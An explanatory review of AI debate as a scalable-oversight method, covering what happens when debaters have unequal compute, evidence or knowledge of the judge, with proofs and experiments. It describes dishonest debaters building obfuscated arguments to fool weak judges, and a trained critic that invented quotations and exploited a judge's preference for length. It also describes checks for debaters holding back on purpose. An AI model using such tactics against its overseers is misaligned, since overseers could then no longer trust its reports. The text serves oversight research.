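# AI debate between unequal debaters: what happens when one side has more compute, evidence or knowledge of the judge

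## How AI debate is meant to work, and the ways debaters can be unequal

AI debate is a proposed method for supervising AI systems whose work people cannot fully check. Two AI systems argue for opposing answers to a question, and a judge, who may be a person or a weaker AI model, picks the winner. Irving, Christiano and Amodei, then at OpenAI, set out the idea in *AI safety via debate* (2018). In their version, the debaters state their answers and then take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit. The judge decides which debater gave the more true and useful information, and one side's win is the other's loss. Developers would use these verdicts as the reward in training, in the hope that correct answers tend to win and the systems learn to give them. Once trained, a system can answer questions without a debate. Researchers class debate under "scalable oversight", the search for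 ways a limited overseer can give accurate feedback to a more capable system.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from software. An AI coder writes a large pull request, a set of proposed changes to a program, and no human has time to read it all. A second AI reviews it and claims that one function returns a wrong value on a certain input. The coder traces the function through that input and argues that the value is right. The reviewer then disputes how an outside library behaves in one step of the trace. The coder cites the library's documentation, and the reviewer replies that the production system runs a different version. The human can settle the debate by looking up the version number, despite having read almost none of the code.

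One small check can stand in for checking the whole program because both sides chose the path that led to it. A competent reviewer who could attack anywhere will have attacked the weakest point, and if that point holds, the rest probably does too. Irving and colleagues compare this with the game of Go. A novice cannot tell whether an expert program's opening move is good, but can watch two strong copies of the program play the game out and then count the score. The method needs evenly matched sides, because a novice would learn very little about a master's opening move from watching the master play a beginner.

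### The conjecture about lying, and its hidden condition

Debate rests on what Irving and colleagues call their central claim, that in a debate it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. They treat this as an empirical question to be tested in each setting. The intuition is that a lie has to fit all the surrounding facts, while the opponent only has to find one that it doesn't fit. In their example, two debaters can see a photograph that the judge cannot. The honest debater says that a small green patch is a cat's eye. The liar, who has claimed the animal is a dog, says the patch is a blade of grass, and then has to explain why there is no green just above or below it.

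An early experiment tested debate between debaters of equal strength, using images of handwritten digits. The judge was a small classifier that saw only six pixels of each image. When the six pixels were random, it named the digit correctly 59.4% of the time. When two debaters took turns choosing the pixels, one arguing for the true digit and one for a false digit, the honest debater won 88.9% of the time. Both debaters chose their moves with the same search program and the same budget of 10,000 simulated continuations per move, so the experiment didn't test what happens when the liar can search far more. The liar did have some advantage, because the experimenters tried all nine possible lies and counted a win for the liar if any of them worked.

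Later in the same paper, Irving and colleagues say the debaters must be roughly matched, because one that is much stronger may tell lies that the other cannot refute. They thought this easy to arrange, since developers can run both debaters from the same weights (the learned numbers that make up a model). In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), which sets out Google DeepMind's safety plans, Shah, Irpan and colleagues also describe debate as a contest between two copies of one AI. They add that whether lies are harder to sustain than to refute is still a major research question.

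### What the theory promises

Theorists measure a debater's strength in computing steps, and they care most about how the number of steps grows with the size of the problem, *n*. Effort is polynomial if it grows like a fixed power of *n*, such as *n*³, and exponential if *n* is in the exponent, as in 2ⁿ. If *n* is 100, *n*³ is a million steps, which a machine doing a billion steps a second finishes in a thousandth of a second. For the same *n*, 2ⁿ is about 1.3 × 10³⁰ steps, which would take that machine about 40 trillion years.

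In a well-designed debate, a judge can use polynomial effort to rule on a question that takes exponential effort to answer. Irving and colleagues use the example of counting the prime numbers below 2ⁿ. One debater, the claimant, states the total and the count for the lower half of the range. If the total is false, the count for at least one half must be false, and the other debater, the challenger, says which. The claimant splits that half again, and so on, until a single number remains and the judge tests whether it is prime. With *n* = 100, the judge does about a hundred small sums and one test.

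The procedure helps a weak judge, but it does not reduce the debaters' own work, so it does not help a weak challenger. To name the false half, the challenger has to know the true counts, and even the fastest counting method that Irving and colleagues cite takes exponential time. Suppose the claimant overstates the total by one, and the challenger can count primes only in ranges of up to about a billion numbers. The challenger must then guess the right half about 70 times in a row before the ranges are short enough to check, and the odds against that are about 10²¹ to one. If it guesses wrong even once, the claimant is left defending a true count and wins.

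A debate procedure can offer two guarantees when the debaters play well, called completeness and soundness. Completeness means that a debater defending a true claim can win whatever the opponent does. Soundness means that a debater defending a false claim will lose to a competent challenger. In the pull request example, correct code can be approved however the reviewer attacks it, and broken code will be rejected if the reviewer is good enough. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) restates completeness formally for one well-known procedure, as the guarantee that every true claim has a strategy that wins with probability at least two-thirds against every opposing strategy.

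Soundness, as defined, depends heavily on the challenger being "competent". Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest challenger in their procedure can win on average with computing effort "comparable" to the dishonest side's, by which they mean not too much greater. The result doesn't cover a challenger with a hundredth of the dishonest side's compute. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) identifies another limit in that result. Some winning reply exists for each dishonest strategy, but the right reply may depend on that strategy in complicated ways. A debater with fewer resources for studying its opponent would do better with a reply that works against every opponent, and the newer paper's procedure offers one.

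Experimenters usually report judge accuracy, the share of debates in which the judge picks the true answer. A judge who guesses between two answers scores 50% on average. Accuracy depends on the particular debaters and judge, so it can be poor even under a procedure with excellent guarantees if the debaters never find the winning strategies. It also combines two kinds of error, approving bad work and rejecting good work. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, preferred a measure that gives correct and incorrect answers equal weight, because accuracy can be high for a judge that always gives the same verdict.

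### The gap that most experiments study

In most debate experiments, the inequality is between the debaters and the judge, not between the two debaters. These experiments imitate a future in which people oversee AI systems more capable than themselves. Some hide information from the judge. The talk *Empirical Progress on Debate* describes tests in which the debaters have read a story of 5,000 to 8,000 words and can quote from it, while the judge has not seen it. Other experiments use a weaker model as the judge. In one of the five pairings that Elasky and colleagues tested, the debater model could solve 62.5% of a set of logic puzzles by itself, while the judge could solve 12.5%.

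*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) explicitly describes this design. The debater stayed the same throughout, so all the variation in the capability gap came from the judge. Holland and colleagues observe that theorists, too, have mostly studied what a verifier can check when it has less computing power than the systems it oversees. Such work can show that debate helps a weak judge, but it doesn't directly address what happens when a debater is weak. From here on, "resource gap" means only a difference between the two debaters.

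### Four kinds of resource gap

Debaters have unequal compute when one is allowed more calculation than the other. The side with more can reason for longer before it speaks, write and discard more drafts, or search further ahead. For example, a coder might have two hours of machine time to work on a pull request, while the reviewer has two minutes to check it.

Debaters can also differ in the evidence they can see and the tools they can use. One reviewer might be able to open every file and run the program, while another gets only a printout of the changed lines. More compute does not always make up for this. In the library example, a reviewer who cannot check which version the production system runs will not be able to work it out by thinking longer.

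Skill at arguing is the ability to turn knowledge into persuasive statements, and a debater can have the knowledge without the skill. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a Google DeepMind study, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model as a critic of mathematical solutions. The critic learned to label solutions correct or incorrect accurately when it was rewarded for doing so, but improved only slowly when it was rewarded for convincing a fixed judge of the true verdict. Kenton and colleagues suspect this was because the judge was too hard to persuade or its verdicts were too noisy.

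Knowledge of the judge is more specific than skill, because it means knowing what sways this particular judge, whether or not it is a good argument. In preliminary runs by the same team, critics with no word limit wrote longer and longer critiques and soon won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured length. A debater that has practised against one judge thousands of times will have learned such preferences, which a newcomer with equal general ability would not know. The four kinds of inequality can also lead to one another. For example, a debater with spare compute and a copy of the judge can use them to practise and learn what sways it.

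### How copies of one model become unequal

Debaters can be unequal even when they are the same model. Kenton and colleagues trained a single model in both roles, and the critic dominated until they limited its critiques to 150 words or fewer. This limit handicaps the critic, since it did not apply to the solution being critiqued, and the team concedes that it can keep a critic from explaining a subtle error properly. In preliminary runs, they also tried a critic that did not train alongside the solver, but this did no better than training with no critic.

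Debaters can also be unequal because a developer who wants every piece of work reviewed has reason to spend little on each review. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, describe OpenAI's automated code reviewer, which was handling more than 100,000 outside pull requests a day by October 2025. The reviewer and OpenAI's AI coder are the same underlying model with different tasks. Even on a small fraction of the coder's budget, the reviewer found a large share of known serious bugs, which is encouraging for the side with the smaller budget. But as the budget shrank, the reviewer's performance fell faster on AI-written code than on human-written code. The test covered only problems people had already confirmed, so it could not count bugs that everybody had missed.

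Access to evidence can also be unequal. An AI coder has usually worked inside the project, run its tests and seen them fail. According to Trębacz and colleagues, most earlier automated reviewers received only the changed lines and perhaps a little surrounding text. When the team gave a reviewer the whole repository and let it run code, it caught more critical issues and raised fewer false alarms.

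Developers sometimes choose different models on purpose. GitHub's coding assistant, Copilot CLI, has a built-in critic called the rubber duck agent. GitHub's *About the rubber duck agent* explains that the critic runs on a different model from the coder so that it is less likely to share the coder's blind spots. In May, GitHub (2026) announced Claude critics for sessions that run on GPT models, and GPT-5.5 critics for sessions that run on Claude. The critic can read the code but cannot edit files. This is not a full debate, because the coder decides what to do with the criticism. Using different models makes the critic more independent of the coder, but it also means the two may not be equally strong.

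Developers could also make debaters unequal on purpose, to test whether one is holding back. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues suggest freezing one debater and continuing to train its opponent. If the frozen debater's reward barely falls, that is some evidence that it had not been holding back. Their safety case also requires that honesty win for debaters with realistic limits on computing, and they say it remains unclear whether debate can achieve that.

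### Why it matters which side is richer

If the debater with more resources wins 80% of the time, whichever answer it defends, then judge accuracy is 80% when that debater is honest and 20%, far worse than chance, when it is dishonest. An experimenter who assigned the true answer at random would report 50% accuracy and might conclude that the debates were uninformative, even though the debater with more resources usually won.

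A resource imbalance that favors the honest debater is mostly better than the reverse, but it still has weaknesses. A dishonest debater with few resources can still bluff, because bluffing takes little effort. When Kenton and colleagues weakened their judge, the critic began inventing quotations from the solution and falsely claiming that the solver had misread the question, and the judge was easily swayed. Giving the solver a turn to reply improved the judging, so an honest debater's extra resources help most when the rules let it use them. A slower danger is that a coder who wins every debate against a weak reviewer hasn't really been tested, and a judge who gets used to siding with the stronger debater will keep doing so when that debater is wrong.

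Defending the true answer also doesn't oblige a debater to be candid about everything else. Holland and colleagues point out that the debater still chooses which true things to say, in what order and how to frame them, and can use those choices to pursue another aim while the verdict stays correct. In their model, small distortions don't change the result of the debate, and more compute can widen the range of distortions a debater can introduce and still win.

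A dishonest debater with more resources than its opponent puts the central conjecture in doubt. It can search through many false arguments for the one this judge finds most convincing, or place the error where its opponent will not have time to look. It can also build an obfuscated argument, split into steps so that neither side can find the error even if both know there is one. The judge then hears a confident case and either a weak reply or no objection at all. In code review, the judge cannot tell whether the reviewer found nothing because the code is sound or because the reviewer ran out of resources. Trębacz and colleagues therefore call over-reliance a serious risk, since teams may start to treat a clean review as a guarantee.

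Either the coder or the reviewer may be the dishonest debater with the advantage. A lying reviewer then gets good code rejected, which is a failure of completeness, while a lying coder gets bad code approved, which is a failure of soundness. Soundness failures are worse in training because, according to Elasky and colleagues, rejecting a good answer only withholds a reward, while approving a bad one teaches the system that flawed reasoning is acceptable.

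## Proofs about an honest debater facing a liar with unlimited compute

Theorists have proved that an honest debater can beat a liar with any amount of compute, provided the honest debater has enough compute to check the whole argument. This result came five years after the first proofs, which put no limit on either debater's compute and so did not cover an honest debater with limited compute.

### Debaters who never run out of compute

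In 2018, Irving and colleagues showed that if both debaters play perfectly, a judge using polynomial time can settle any question in a class called PSPACE. This class contains every yes-or-no problem that a computer can solve using memory that grows polynomially with the size of the question, however long the computer takes. Examples include working out who wins a turn-limited game of Go under perfect play, and predicting a physical process exponentially many steps ahead if a polynomial amount of memory can describe its state.

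The proof adds one round at a time. A judge alone can answer only questions it can solve itself. If one debater may show it evidence, the judge can also settle questions whose answers are hard to find but easy to check, such as whether a very large sudoku has a solution. If an opponent may reply, the claim becomes "there is a statement to which every reply fails". Each further round adds another layer of "there is" and "for every", and when the number of rounds can grow polynomially with the length of the question, these nested claims cover all of PSPACE.

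One failed reply can stand for every other reply only if the opponent picked the best one, and finding the best one takes compute. An opponent who searched a thousandth of the possible replies has shown only that nothing in that thousandth works. Irving and colleagues give both debaters "arbitrary computational power" and call their result an analogy. Because it assumes equal debaters, we can't use it to predict how an honest debater with less compute would do.

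*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) measures the judge's workload by how many bits of a debate the judge has to read, a number called debate query complexity. For any problem that debate can efficiently decide, this number grows only like log *n*, where *n* is the length of the question in bits. To achieve this, one debater writes out the entire calculation by which the judge would have reached a verdict, down to single logical operations. The other debater gives the address of one faulty operation. The judge reads that address, the operation's claimed output and its two inputs, which comes to about log₂ *m* + 3 bits for a calculation with *m* operations.

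For a question of a million bits, the team estimates that the judge needs to read around 20 bits. That figure is the minimum when the answer depends on every bit of the question. If the judge's own calculation took *n*² operations for an *n*-bit question, the formula would give 43, which is still tiny. But the challenger has to find a fault before it can point the judge to it, and the proof assumes that both debaters have unlimited compute. The team lists debaters with limited compute as an open problem.

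### Obfuscated arguments

When debaters have limits, the honest one can lose even if the two are equal. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes obfuscated arguments, which have so few flawed steps that neither debater can find them, even though both know the conclusion is false.

Their simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two large primes. A computer can quickly show that the number is not prime without finding its factors, but in 2020 nobody had a practical way to find them. Suppose the dishonest debater claims that the number is prime. In a slightly adapted version of the example, the liar points out that if the number were not prime, it would have a factor between 2 and its square root. The liar then divides this range into a million intervals and claims that none contains a factor.

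Exactly one of those million claims is false. The honest debater knows this because the quick test has shown that the number isn't prime, but it can't identify the false claim without knowing roughly where the smaller factor lies. If it picks an interval at random, the liar defends a true claim and wins 999,999 times out of a million. Even if the honest debater guesses correctly, the liar can split that interval into another million pieces.

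The liar doesn't know the factors either, and it needed almost no compute to make the argument. In the worst case, a liar can produce in polynomial time an argument that an honest debater needs exponential time to refute, so the honest debater can have far too little compute even if both debaters have equal amounts.

The judge can't solve this by refusing to believe long arguments, because the honest debater has one to defend too, consisting of the quick test and a proof that the test is reliable. The liar can claim that this proof has a mistake somewhere, just as the honest debater claims about the liar's argument, and neither can locate the mistake. Checking individual steps is unlikely to help the judge, because all the steps in the honest argument are right and so are almost all the steps in the dishonest one. Barnes and Christiano concede that a judge could probably tell these particular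 arguments apart. The honest debater can point out that finding a mistake in a short proof is much easier than factoring a huge number, so a failure to find one is stronger evidence that there isn't one. They worry about cases where the judge has no such clue.

Such arguments are easy to construct. Suppose a liar has to defend a false claim F. It picks a statement A whose truth neither side can settle, then asserts that A is true and that if A is true, so is F. Exactly one of these assertions is false, the second if A is true and the first if A is false, but nobody can tell which. The liar can split both assertions again in a similar way, which gives four claims with one falsehood among them, then eight, and about a million after twenty rounds. In a debate in ordinary language, the liar looks for a sub-claim that supports the false answer, sounds like something an honest debater would say,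 and has about an even chance of being true.

Barnes and Christiano came to the problem through debates between people at OpenAI in 2019, which they and their colleagues describe in *Writeup*. Two people who understood a physics puzzle argued before a judge who did not, one for the right answer and the other for a wrong one. One puzzle asks whether the water level falls, stays the same or rises when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble in it melts. The team wanted judges to be right more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes. The early debates did not work reliably even with clever, motivated judges who spent about an hour, because dishonest debaters dodged questions and changed what their words meant. The team responded by limiting each round to a single sub-claim and introducing cross-examination, in which a debater questions a copy of its opponent from an earlier point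 in the debate that cannot see what has happened since.

These repairs helped with evasion and ambiguity but not with obfuscation. Barnes and Christiano report that, as far as they could tell, they could construct obfuscated arguments for every physics question they were studying. The honest arguments didn't look clearly different from the obfuscated ones. One had around 30 claims with less than half of it spelled out, and a judge would often have needed to be at least 99% sure of a claim to side with the honest debater. This evidence comes from examples worked out by a small group and doesn't establish how often such arguments would win. Still, people came up with them naturally. In a later paper on prover-estimator debate, Brown-Cohen and colleagues take this as a sign that debaters in some settings are likely to drift towards obfuscation.

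Barnes and Christiano concluded that when the honest debater has limited compute, we can essentially trust only claims it has the resources to verify. This rules out a lot, because an expert can often be justifiably 90% confident of something without being able to write, in a reasonable time, an argument that a layperson could check step by step.

### Making the liar write everything down

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) accepted this restriction in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* and found that it allows a very strong guarantee. They assume that the task comes with instructions that break it into small steps, some of which need human judgement, such as deciding whether a scientific study has a clear methodological flaw. They model the person as a human-judgement oracle, which answers one small yes-or-no question at a time. The debaters may consult the oracle as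 often as they like because in practice they would predict what a person would say, so only the judge's questions take up real people's time.

The simplest version of the debate has three steps:

1. The claimant carries out the instructions and writes down every step, including its predictions of the human answers.
2. The challenger points to one step that it says is wrong.
3. The judge checks that step against the earlier entries it depends on, asking a person at most one question. If the step is wrong the challenger wins, and otherwise the claimant does.

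If the claimant's conclusion is false, at least one step in its record must be wrong, because correct steps would lead to a correct conclusion. The honest challenger can find a wrong step by carrying out the instructions itself and looking for the first entry where the two records differ. That entry must be a mistake, because everything before it matches the correct record. If the conclusion is true, the claimant writes the correct record and the challenger has no mistake to point to.

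The other side's cleverness doesn't matter in either case. A liar with unlimited compute can choose where to put the mistake and make everything around it look plausible, but it cannot produce an error-free record of a calculation that reaches the opposite answer. It also cannot use a claim like "this interval contains no factor" as a step, because a person or a single mechanical operation must be able to settle each step.

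"Doubly efficient" means that both the honest debater and the judge do a modest amount of work. The formal definition requires the honest debater to run in polynomial time and still win with probability above one half, whichever side it is on, against any opponent, even one with unlimited time. The conjecture that lying is harder than refuting a lie is a theorem in this model.

The first theorem in the paper concerns a variant that works by repeated halving, like the prime-counting debate. Instead of writing out the whole record, the claimant states only what the computer's memory should contain at each halfway point. For a calculation of a million steps this takes about 20 rounds. If a calculation takes *T* steps and uses an amount of memory *S*, then, up to constant factors:

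- the honest debater needs *T* log *T* time;
- the judge needs *S* log *T* time;
- the number of questions to a person is a constant, which does not grow with *T* at all.

Writing the record out in full leaves the honest debater's bound unchanged but reduces the judge's time to about *l* log *T*, where *l* is the length of one question to a person. The judge saves time because it no longer has to read whole snapshots of the memory.

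### Judges who do not always agree

People disagree with one another, so there may be no single right "yes" or "no" answer to predict. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore have the claimant state a probability at each step. In their example, an AI reviewing studies of whether caffeine helps students learn leaves one out because of a flaw in the study's methods, and says that three-quarters of people would agree about the flaw. If the challenger objects, the judge asks a number of people, and the claimant wins if the share who agree is close enough to three-quarters.

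When nobody objects, the debate must record an answer of yes or no before continuing. Each debater supplies a random number between 0 and 1, and the fractional part of the sum determines which answer is recorded. If either debater chooses honestly, the other cannot rig the result.

Small errors in these probabilities could add up over a long calculation, so the theorem needs another condition. If the probability of every human answer changed by at most δ, the probability of the final answer must change by less than *K* times δ, where *K* measures how sensitive the task is to such changes. Under this condition, the judge accepts true claims at least 60% of the time and false ones at most 40% of the time. The majority verdict of about 130 independent debates would be right around 99% of the time.

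The number of human answers needed to settle a challenge and the honest debater's work now both grow with *K*². For tasks where *K* is nearly as large as *T*, the savings disappear. The constants are also enormous. Even with *K* = 1, the published protocol has the judge collect about 20 million human answers to rule on one disputed step. These constants were presumably chosen to make the proof simple. A practical version would have to use much rougher estimates, which would leave more of the slack that Holland and colleagues showed a debater can use to slant its reports and still win.

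### A fixed minimum, not parity

The honest debater therefore needs a fixed amount of compute, roughly enough to go through the full argument once. If the argument has a billion steps, *T* log *T* is about 30 billion operations. That figure stays the same whether the liar has 30 billion operations or a trillion times as many. A developer who relied on this result would set the reviewer's compute limit by the length of the argument under review and could ignore how much compute the coder had used.

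This works only if the rules fix the length of the argument in advance. Otherwise, a liar with more compute could regain its advantage by writing an argument that its opponent doesn't have enough compute to read.

A challenger can also meet the minimum more easily than a claimant can. In one version of the protocol, the claimant has to come up with a solution, such as a plan for the caffeine review, and then justify it. The theorem counts the compute needed to check the solution but not the compute needed to find it. An honest challenger can work from the liar's plan, but an honest claimant must first find a good one, which could take far more compute than checking it.

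Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, object that debate requires the two models to have the same computational abilities and one of them to be truthful, which may not be realistic. Debate does not always require equal abilities, because doubly-efficient debate works against an opponent with unlimited compute. Their objection about truthfulness does hold, because the proof offers no protection if neither debater is trying to expose errors. The theorem also treats the debaters as equals in one respect, since both can consult the same human-judgement oracle.

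### When the honest side falls short

A challenger with less than the minimum compute can't check every step. If it checks only 1% of the steps, chosen at random, it has a 1% chance of finding a single planted error. That one error can make the final answer wrong even if every later step follows correctly from it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose running the debate without a human after training, and trusting the claimant's answer unless the challenger points out a flaw. A challenger that has run out of compute would then let the error through by saying nothing. An honest claimant below the minimum can't finish writing its record, so it can't defend a true answer.

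Extra compute won't necessarily help a debater that is worse than its opponent at predicting people. If an honest claimant's argument depends on a million human judgements and it predicts 99.99% of them correctly, it still makes about a hundred mistakes. A dishonest challenger that knows the judge better can point to any one of them and win, even if correcting it wouldn't change the conclusion. The version with probabilities is no less strict, since with *K* = 1 the judge rules against a claimant whose stated probability is off by about a sixth of a percentage point. The theorem therefore protects a debater with less compute, but not one with less knowledge of the judge. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that they may be crediting the debaters with too much skill at prediction. They leave open whether approximate predictions could be enough, and what happens when people give wrong answers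 to some questions, which either debater could exploit.

The most serious difficulty is that the full argument may be too long for anyone to write. Brown-Cohen and colleagues explain that in the pull request example, the coder would have to document how and why every piece of the code works, in enough detail to answer any plausible criticism in advance. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a follow-up by the same team, considers an AI that has learned efficient shortcuts. It might reach an answer in a few steps that no person could judge, while the version people can judge is as long as the AI's entire training data.

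The debaters could write less by expanding only the step in dispute. Suppose the AI's own reasoning has a thousand steps, and each would take another thousand to explain to a person. The claimant writes the short version, the challenger picks one step, and the claimant explains only that one. This takes 2,000 written steps instead of a million. But a lying claimant can fill the short version with steps that neither debater knows how to judge, exactly one of which is false. The challenger then has to work through all million steps to find it. The obfuscated arguments problem therefore returns when the debaters try to write less. The follow-up explores letting the challenger set related problems with secretly planted answers, to test whether the claimant can solve problems of that kind. This works in some examples and fails in others.

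For some arguments, no debate protocol can substantially reduce the total work. Suppose a claim rests on ten sub-claims, each of which rests on ten more, and so on for six levels, so that there are a million claims at the bottom and an error in any one of them overturns the conclusion. Doubly-efficient debate can reduce the human's share to a single question, but the debaters must still go through all million claims. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* proves that no protocol can reduce this work by more than a constant factor if the only way to learn about human judgement is to ask questions and see the answers. The proof counts the questions asked by the judge and an honest challenger together, so the limit applies however they divide the work, including in debate, where the challenger does nearly all of it.

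The bound is much lower for arguments whose conclusions hold despite a few errors. Chen and colleagues show that for such arguments the judge doesn't need a second debater, so there is no resource gap. If the conclusion holds when as many as 1% of the human answers are wrong, one of their protocols needs only on the order of a hundred checks, but it protects only against a liar with polynomial compute. Other versions withstand a liar with unlimited compute but require more work from the judge. When a challenger lacks the resources to read the whole argument, this robustness lets it estimate or sample instead of finding the exact error.

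## Protocols in which the challenger estimates or samples instead of finding the error

Two newer protocols do not require the challenger to find the error. In prover-estimator debate, the challenger estimates how likely each part of the argument is to be true. This protocol gives no guarantee to an honest challenger with less compute than the liar. In a later protocol, the challenger checks randomly chosen parts of the argument, with the odds of choosing each part calculated from the argument's structure. This works even if the liar has unlimited compute. Both protocols are practical only for arguments that still hold despite a few mistakes.

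Both sets of authors call the debater that defends an answer Alice and the challenger Bob.

### Prover-estimator debate, round by round

Brown-Cohen and colleagues introduced prover-estimator debate in 2025. In the July 2026 version of their paper, which repairs an error that they found in the original main theorem, Alice begins by answering a yes-or-no question. Bob then states the probability that the true answer is yes. Each round after that has four steps:

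1. Alice says whether Bob's probability for the current claim is too low, too high or about right. She also splits the claim into a fixed number of sub-claims, *q*.
2. Bob gives a probability for each sub-claim. These can depend on one another, so he can express a belief such as "exactly one of these is false".
3. The protocol marks each sub-claim true or false at random, using Bob's probabilities, and works out whether the current claim would then hold. On average, Alice gains if Bob's new probabilities contradict his earlier one in the direction she named, and loses if they contradict it in the other direction.
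4. Alice picks a sub-claim that she thinks Bob has misjudged, and it becomes the current claim.

After *d* rounds of splitting, the judge rules on the last claim. Alice then wins the difference between that ruling and Bob's probability from Bob if she named the right direction, and loses it to him otherwise.

In earlier recursive debates, the challenger chose which sub-claim to dispute, so an error that nobody could find helped the liar. In this protocol, the challenger, Bob, estimates how likely each sub-claim is to be true, and Alice has to show where he is wrong. Suppose Alice splits a false claim into ten sub-claims, exactly one of which is false, and neither side can tell which, as with the claim that RSA-2048 is prime. Bob gives each sub-claim a 90% chance of being true. If Alice picks one for the judge and says that 90% is too low, she gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9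 the tenth time, so on average she gains nothing.

An honest Alice also needs protection from a Bob who gives false probabilities, and how much she has depends on the argument's stability number, ρ. The error in the main claim's probability is at most ρ times the largest error in Bob's probabilities for the sub-claims. If ρ is 4, errors of up to one percentage point in the sub-claims' probabilities move the main claim's probability by at most four points.

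The stakes rise by a factor of ρ each round to make up for this. With ρ = 4 and *d* = 3, Alice can earn 1/256 at the start if Bob's first probability favours her answer. The stakes are then 1/64, 1/16 and 1/4 in the three rounds of splitting, and 1 for the judge's ruling.

Suppose Alice correctly answers yes and Bob says 50%, though he knows the answer is yes. Alice loses 1/512, which is half of the starting reward. But to stay consistent with his answer, Bob must be off by at least 1/8 on some sub-claim, then by 1/32 on a part of that sub-claim, and then by 1/128 on the claim that the judge rules on. Alice tracks the error through each step and gains 1/128, four times what she lost. If Bob switches to honest probabilities earlier, he contradicts his previous answer and loses the same 1/128.

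An honest Alice therefore earns an average reward of at least 1/ρ^(*d*+1), here 1/256, however much compute Bob has. This holds only if her argument is stable and she can correctly answer every sub-claim that might come up.

### What "comparable" compute can mean

Theorem 6.1 also limits what a dishonest Alice can earn. For any strategy she adopts, some strategy for Bob keeps her average reward below *P*/ρ^(*d*+1) + η, where *P* is the share of questions she answers correctly and η is a margin of error. Bob's strategy needs a number of calls to Alice's own abilities of the order of

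*q* · 2^(3*q*) · *n* · *d*² / η²

where *n* is the length of the question in bits. The exponential factor is there because Bob keeps a probability for every possible combination of true and false sub-claims. The division by η² reflects how precise his probabilities must be.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues call this effort "comparable" to Alice's because, for a fixed *q*, it grows only polynomially, but it can still be very large. In the example, honesty guarantees Alice only 1/256, so η must be smaller than that, or lying might earn her just as much. If η is 1/512, then 1/η² is 262,144. To guarantee that a fully trained Alice gets fewer than 5% of questions wrong, the theory requires an η of 1/25,600, which makes 1/η² about 655 million. Splitting each claim into ten sub-claims multiplies the effort by about another ten billion.

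These figures are upper limits from a proof, and nobody has shown that Bob needs this much. But the theorem gives no guarantee when Bob has less compute than Alice.

A reader of *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), a post that explains the protocol in plainer terms, asked what happens if Alice knows where the flaw is and Bob doesn't. Irving replied that in the theory both debaters have the same abilities, as if they were copies of one model. If Alice were a stronger or very different model, he wrote, she could be expected to find arguments that Bob could not defend against. He thinks any result of this kind needs some assurance that Bob knows what Alice knows. The protocol therefore protects an honest Alice from a stronger Bob, but not an honest Bob from a much stronger Alice.

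The proof also shows that a good strategy for Bob exists without giving a practical way to find it. It starts with uniform guesses and corrects them wherever Alice could tell them from the truth. Each correction uses the true answers, which Bob could obtain only with exponential compute, so he could run the finished strategy but not the procedure that produces it. In practice, training would have to find a similar strategy, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend updating Bob several times for every update to Alice.

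### Sampling sub-claims instead of estimating them

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun, Chen and Brown-Cohen, 2026) replaces Bob's estimates with random sampling. In its main example, an AI research assistant says that a statistical assumption is justified, and the parties agree to accept this claim if most published papers in the field are correct and support it.

Suppose there are 99 papers and Alice says that 66 of them support the claim. If the claim is false, at most 49 do, so Alice is wrong about at least 17 of the 66. If Bob picks one of the 66 at random, the chance that Alice is wrong about it is at least 17 in 66, or just over a quarter. He does not need to know which papers she is wrong about, or to have read any of them.

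Alice then defends her statement about that paper by splitting it into 99 sub-claims, and Bob samples again. If this happens at three levels before the judge rules, and Bob has at least a 1-in-4 chance of following the lie at each level, he has at least a 1-in-64 chance of catching Alice in each run. About 190 runs give him a 95% chance of catching her at least once. The full tree has 99³, or 970,299, claims at the bottom.

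Not every argument calls for equal odds. Bob calculates them as follows:

1. He considers every set of sub-claims that would overturn the main claim if Alice were wrong about all of them.
2. He gives each sub-claim a weight of zero or more, so that the weights in every such set add up to at least 1. Among the possible choices, he takes the one with the smallest overall total.
3. He picks each sub-claim with a probability equal to its share of the total.

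The smallest total is called the fractional block sensitivity. Brown-Cohen and colleagues show that it equals ρ. In the example, any 17 of the 66 papers would overturn the claim, so each paper gets a weight of 1/17 and ρ is 66/17, or about 3.9. If the claim also depended on one dataset being genuine, that sub-claim would need a weight of 1 by itself. Bob would then check the dataset about 20% of the time and any particular paper about 1% of the time.

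By contrast, a single false step overturns an argument in which all 99 steps must hold, so every step gets a weight of 1 and ρ is 99. At three levels, Bob's guaranteed chance of catching a lie falls to one in 970,299, and sampling saves no work over checking the whole tree. A claim that 50 of the 99 papers support the assumption still has a ρ of 50, because one mistake would remove the majority. The rules therefore set a maximum ρ in advance, and Alice loses immediately if she offers an argument that exceeds it. A dishonest Bob can't abuse this rule, because anyone can recalculate ρ.

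The guarantee holds against any Alice because she has to commit to her answers before Bob draws. If her answer to the current claim is false, some of her answers below it must also be wrong, and together they have a weight of at least 1. She can choose where to put these errors, but Bob still has at least a 1-in-ρ chance of drawing one, whatever she knows and however long she has prepared.

An honest Bob still needs enough resources for the repeated runs, and the protocol relies heavily on the judge. Each run can end with a question to a person, so a claim might need 190 answers. Doubly-efficient debate needs only one answer but requires the debaters to work through the full argument. The repeated-run protocol's proof also assumes that the judge's final rulings are correct. If the judge wrongly ruled against an honest Alice in 1% of runs, she would lose at least one of 190 runs about 85%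 of the time. A single loss would no longer show that she had lied, and Bob would need many more runs to distinguish her from a liar who loses one run in 64.

People must also be able to recognise whether a set of sub-claims settles the claim above it. If Alice knows the judge well, she might look for a split that seems valid but isn't, and Bob's odds would not help with that.

### The most that any protocol can save

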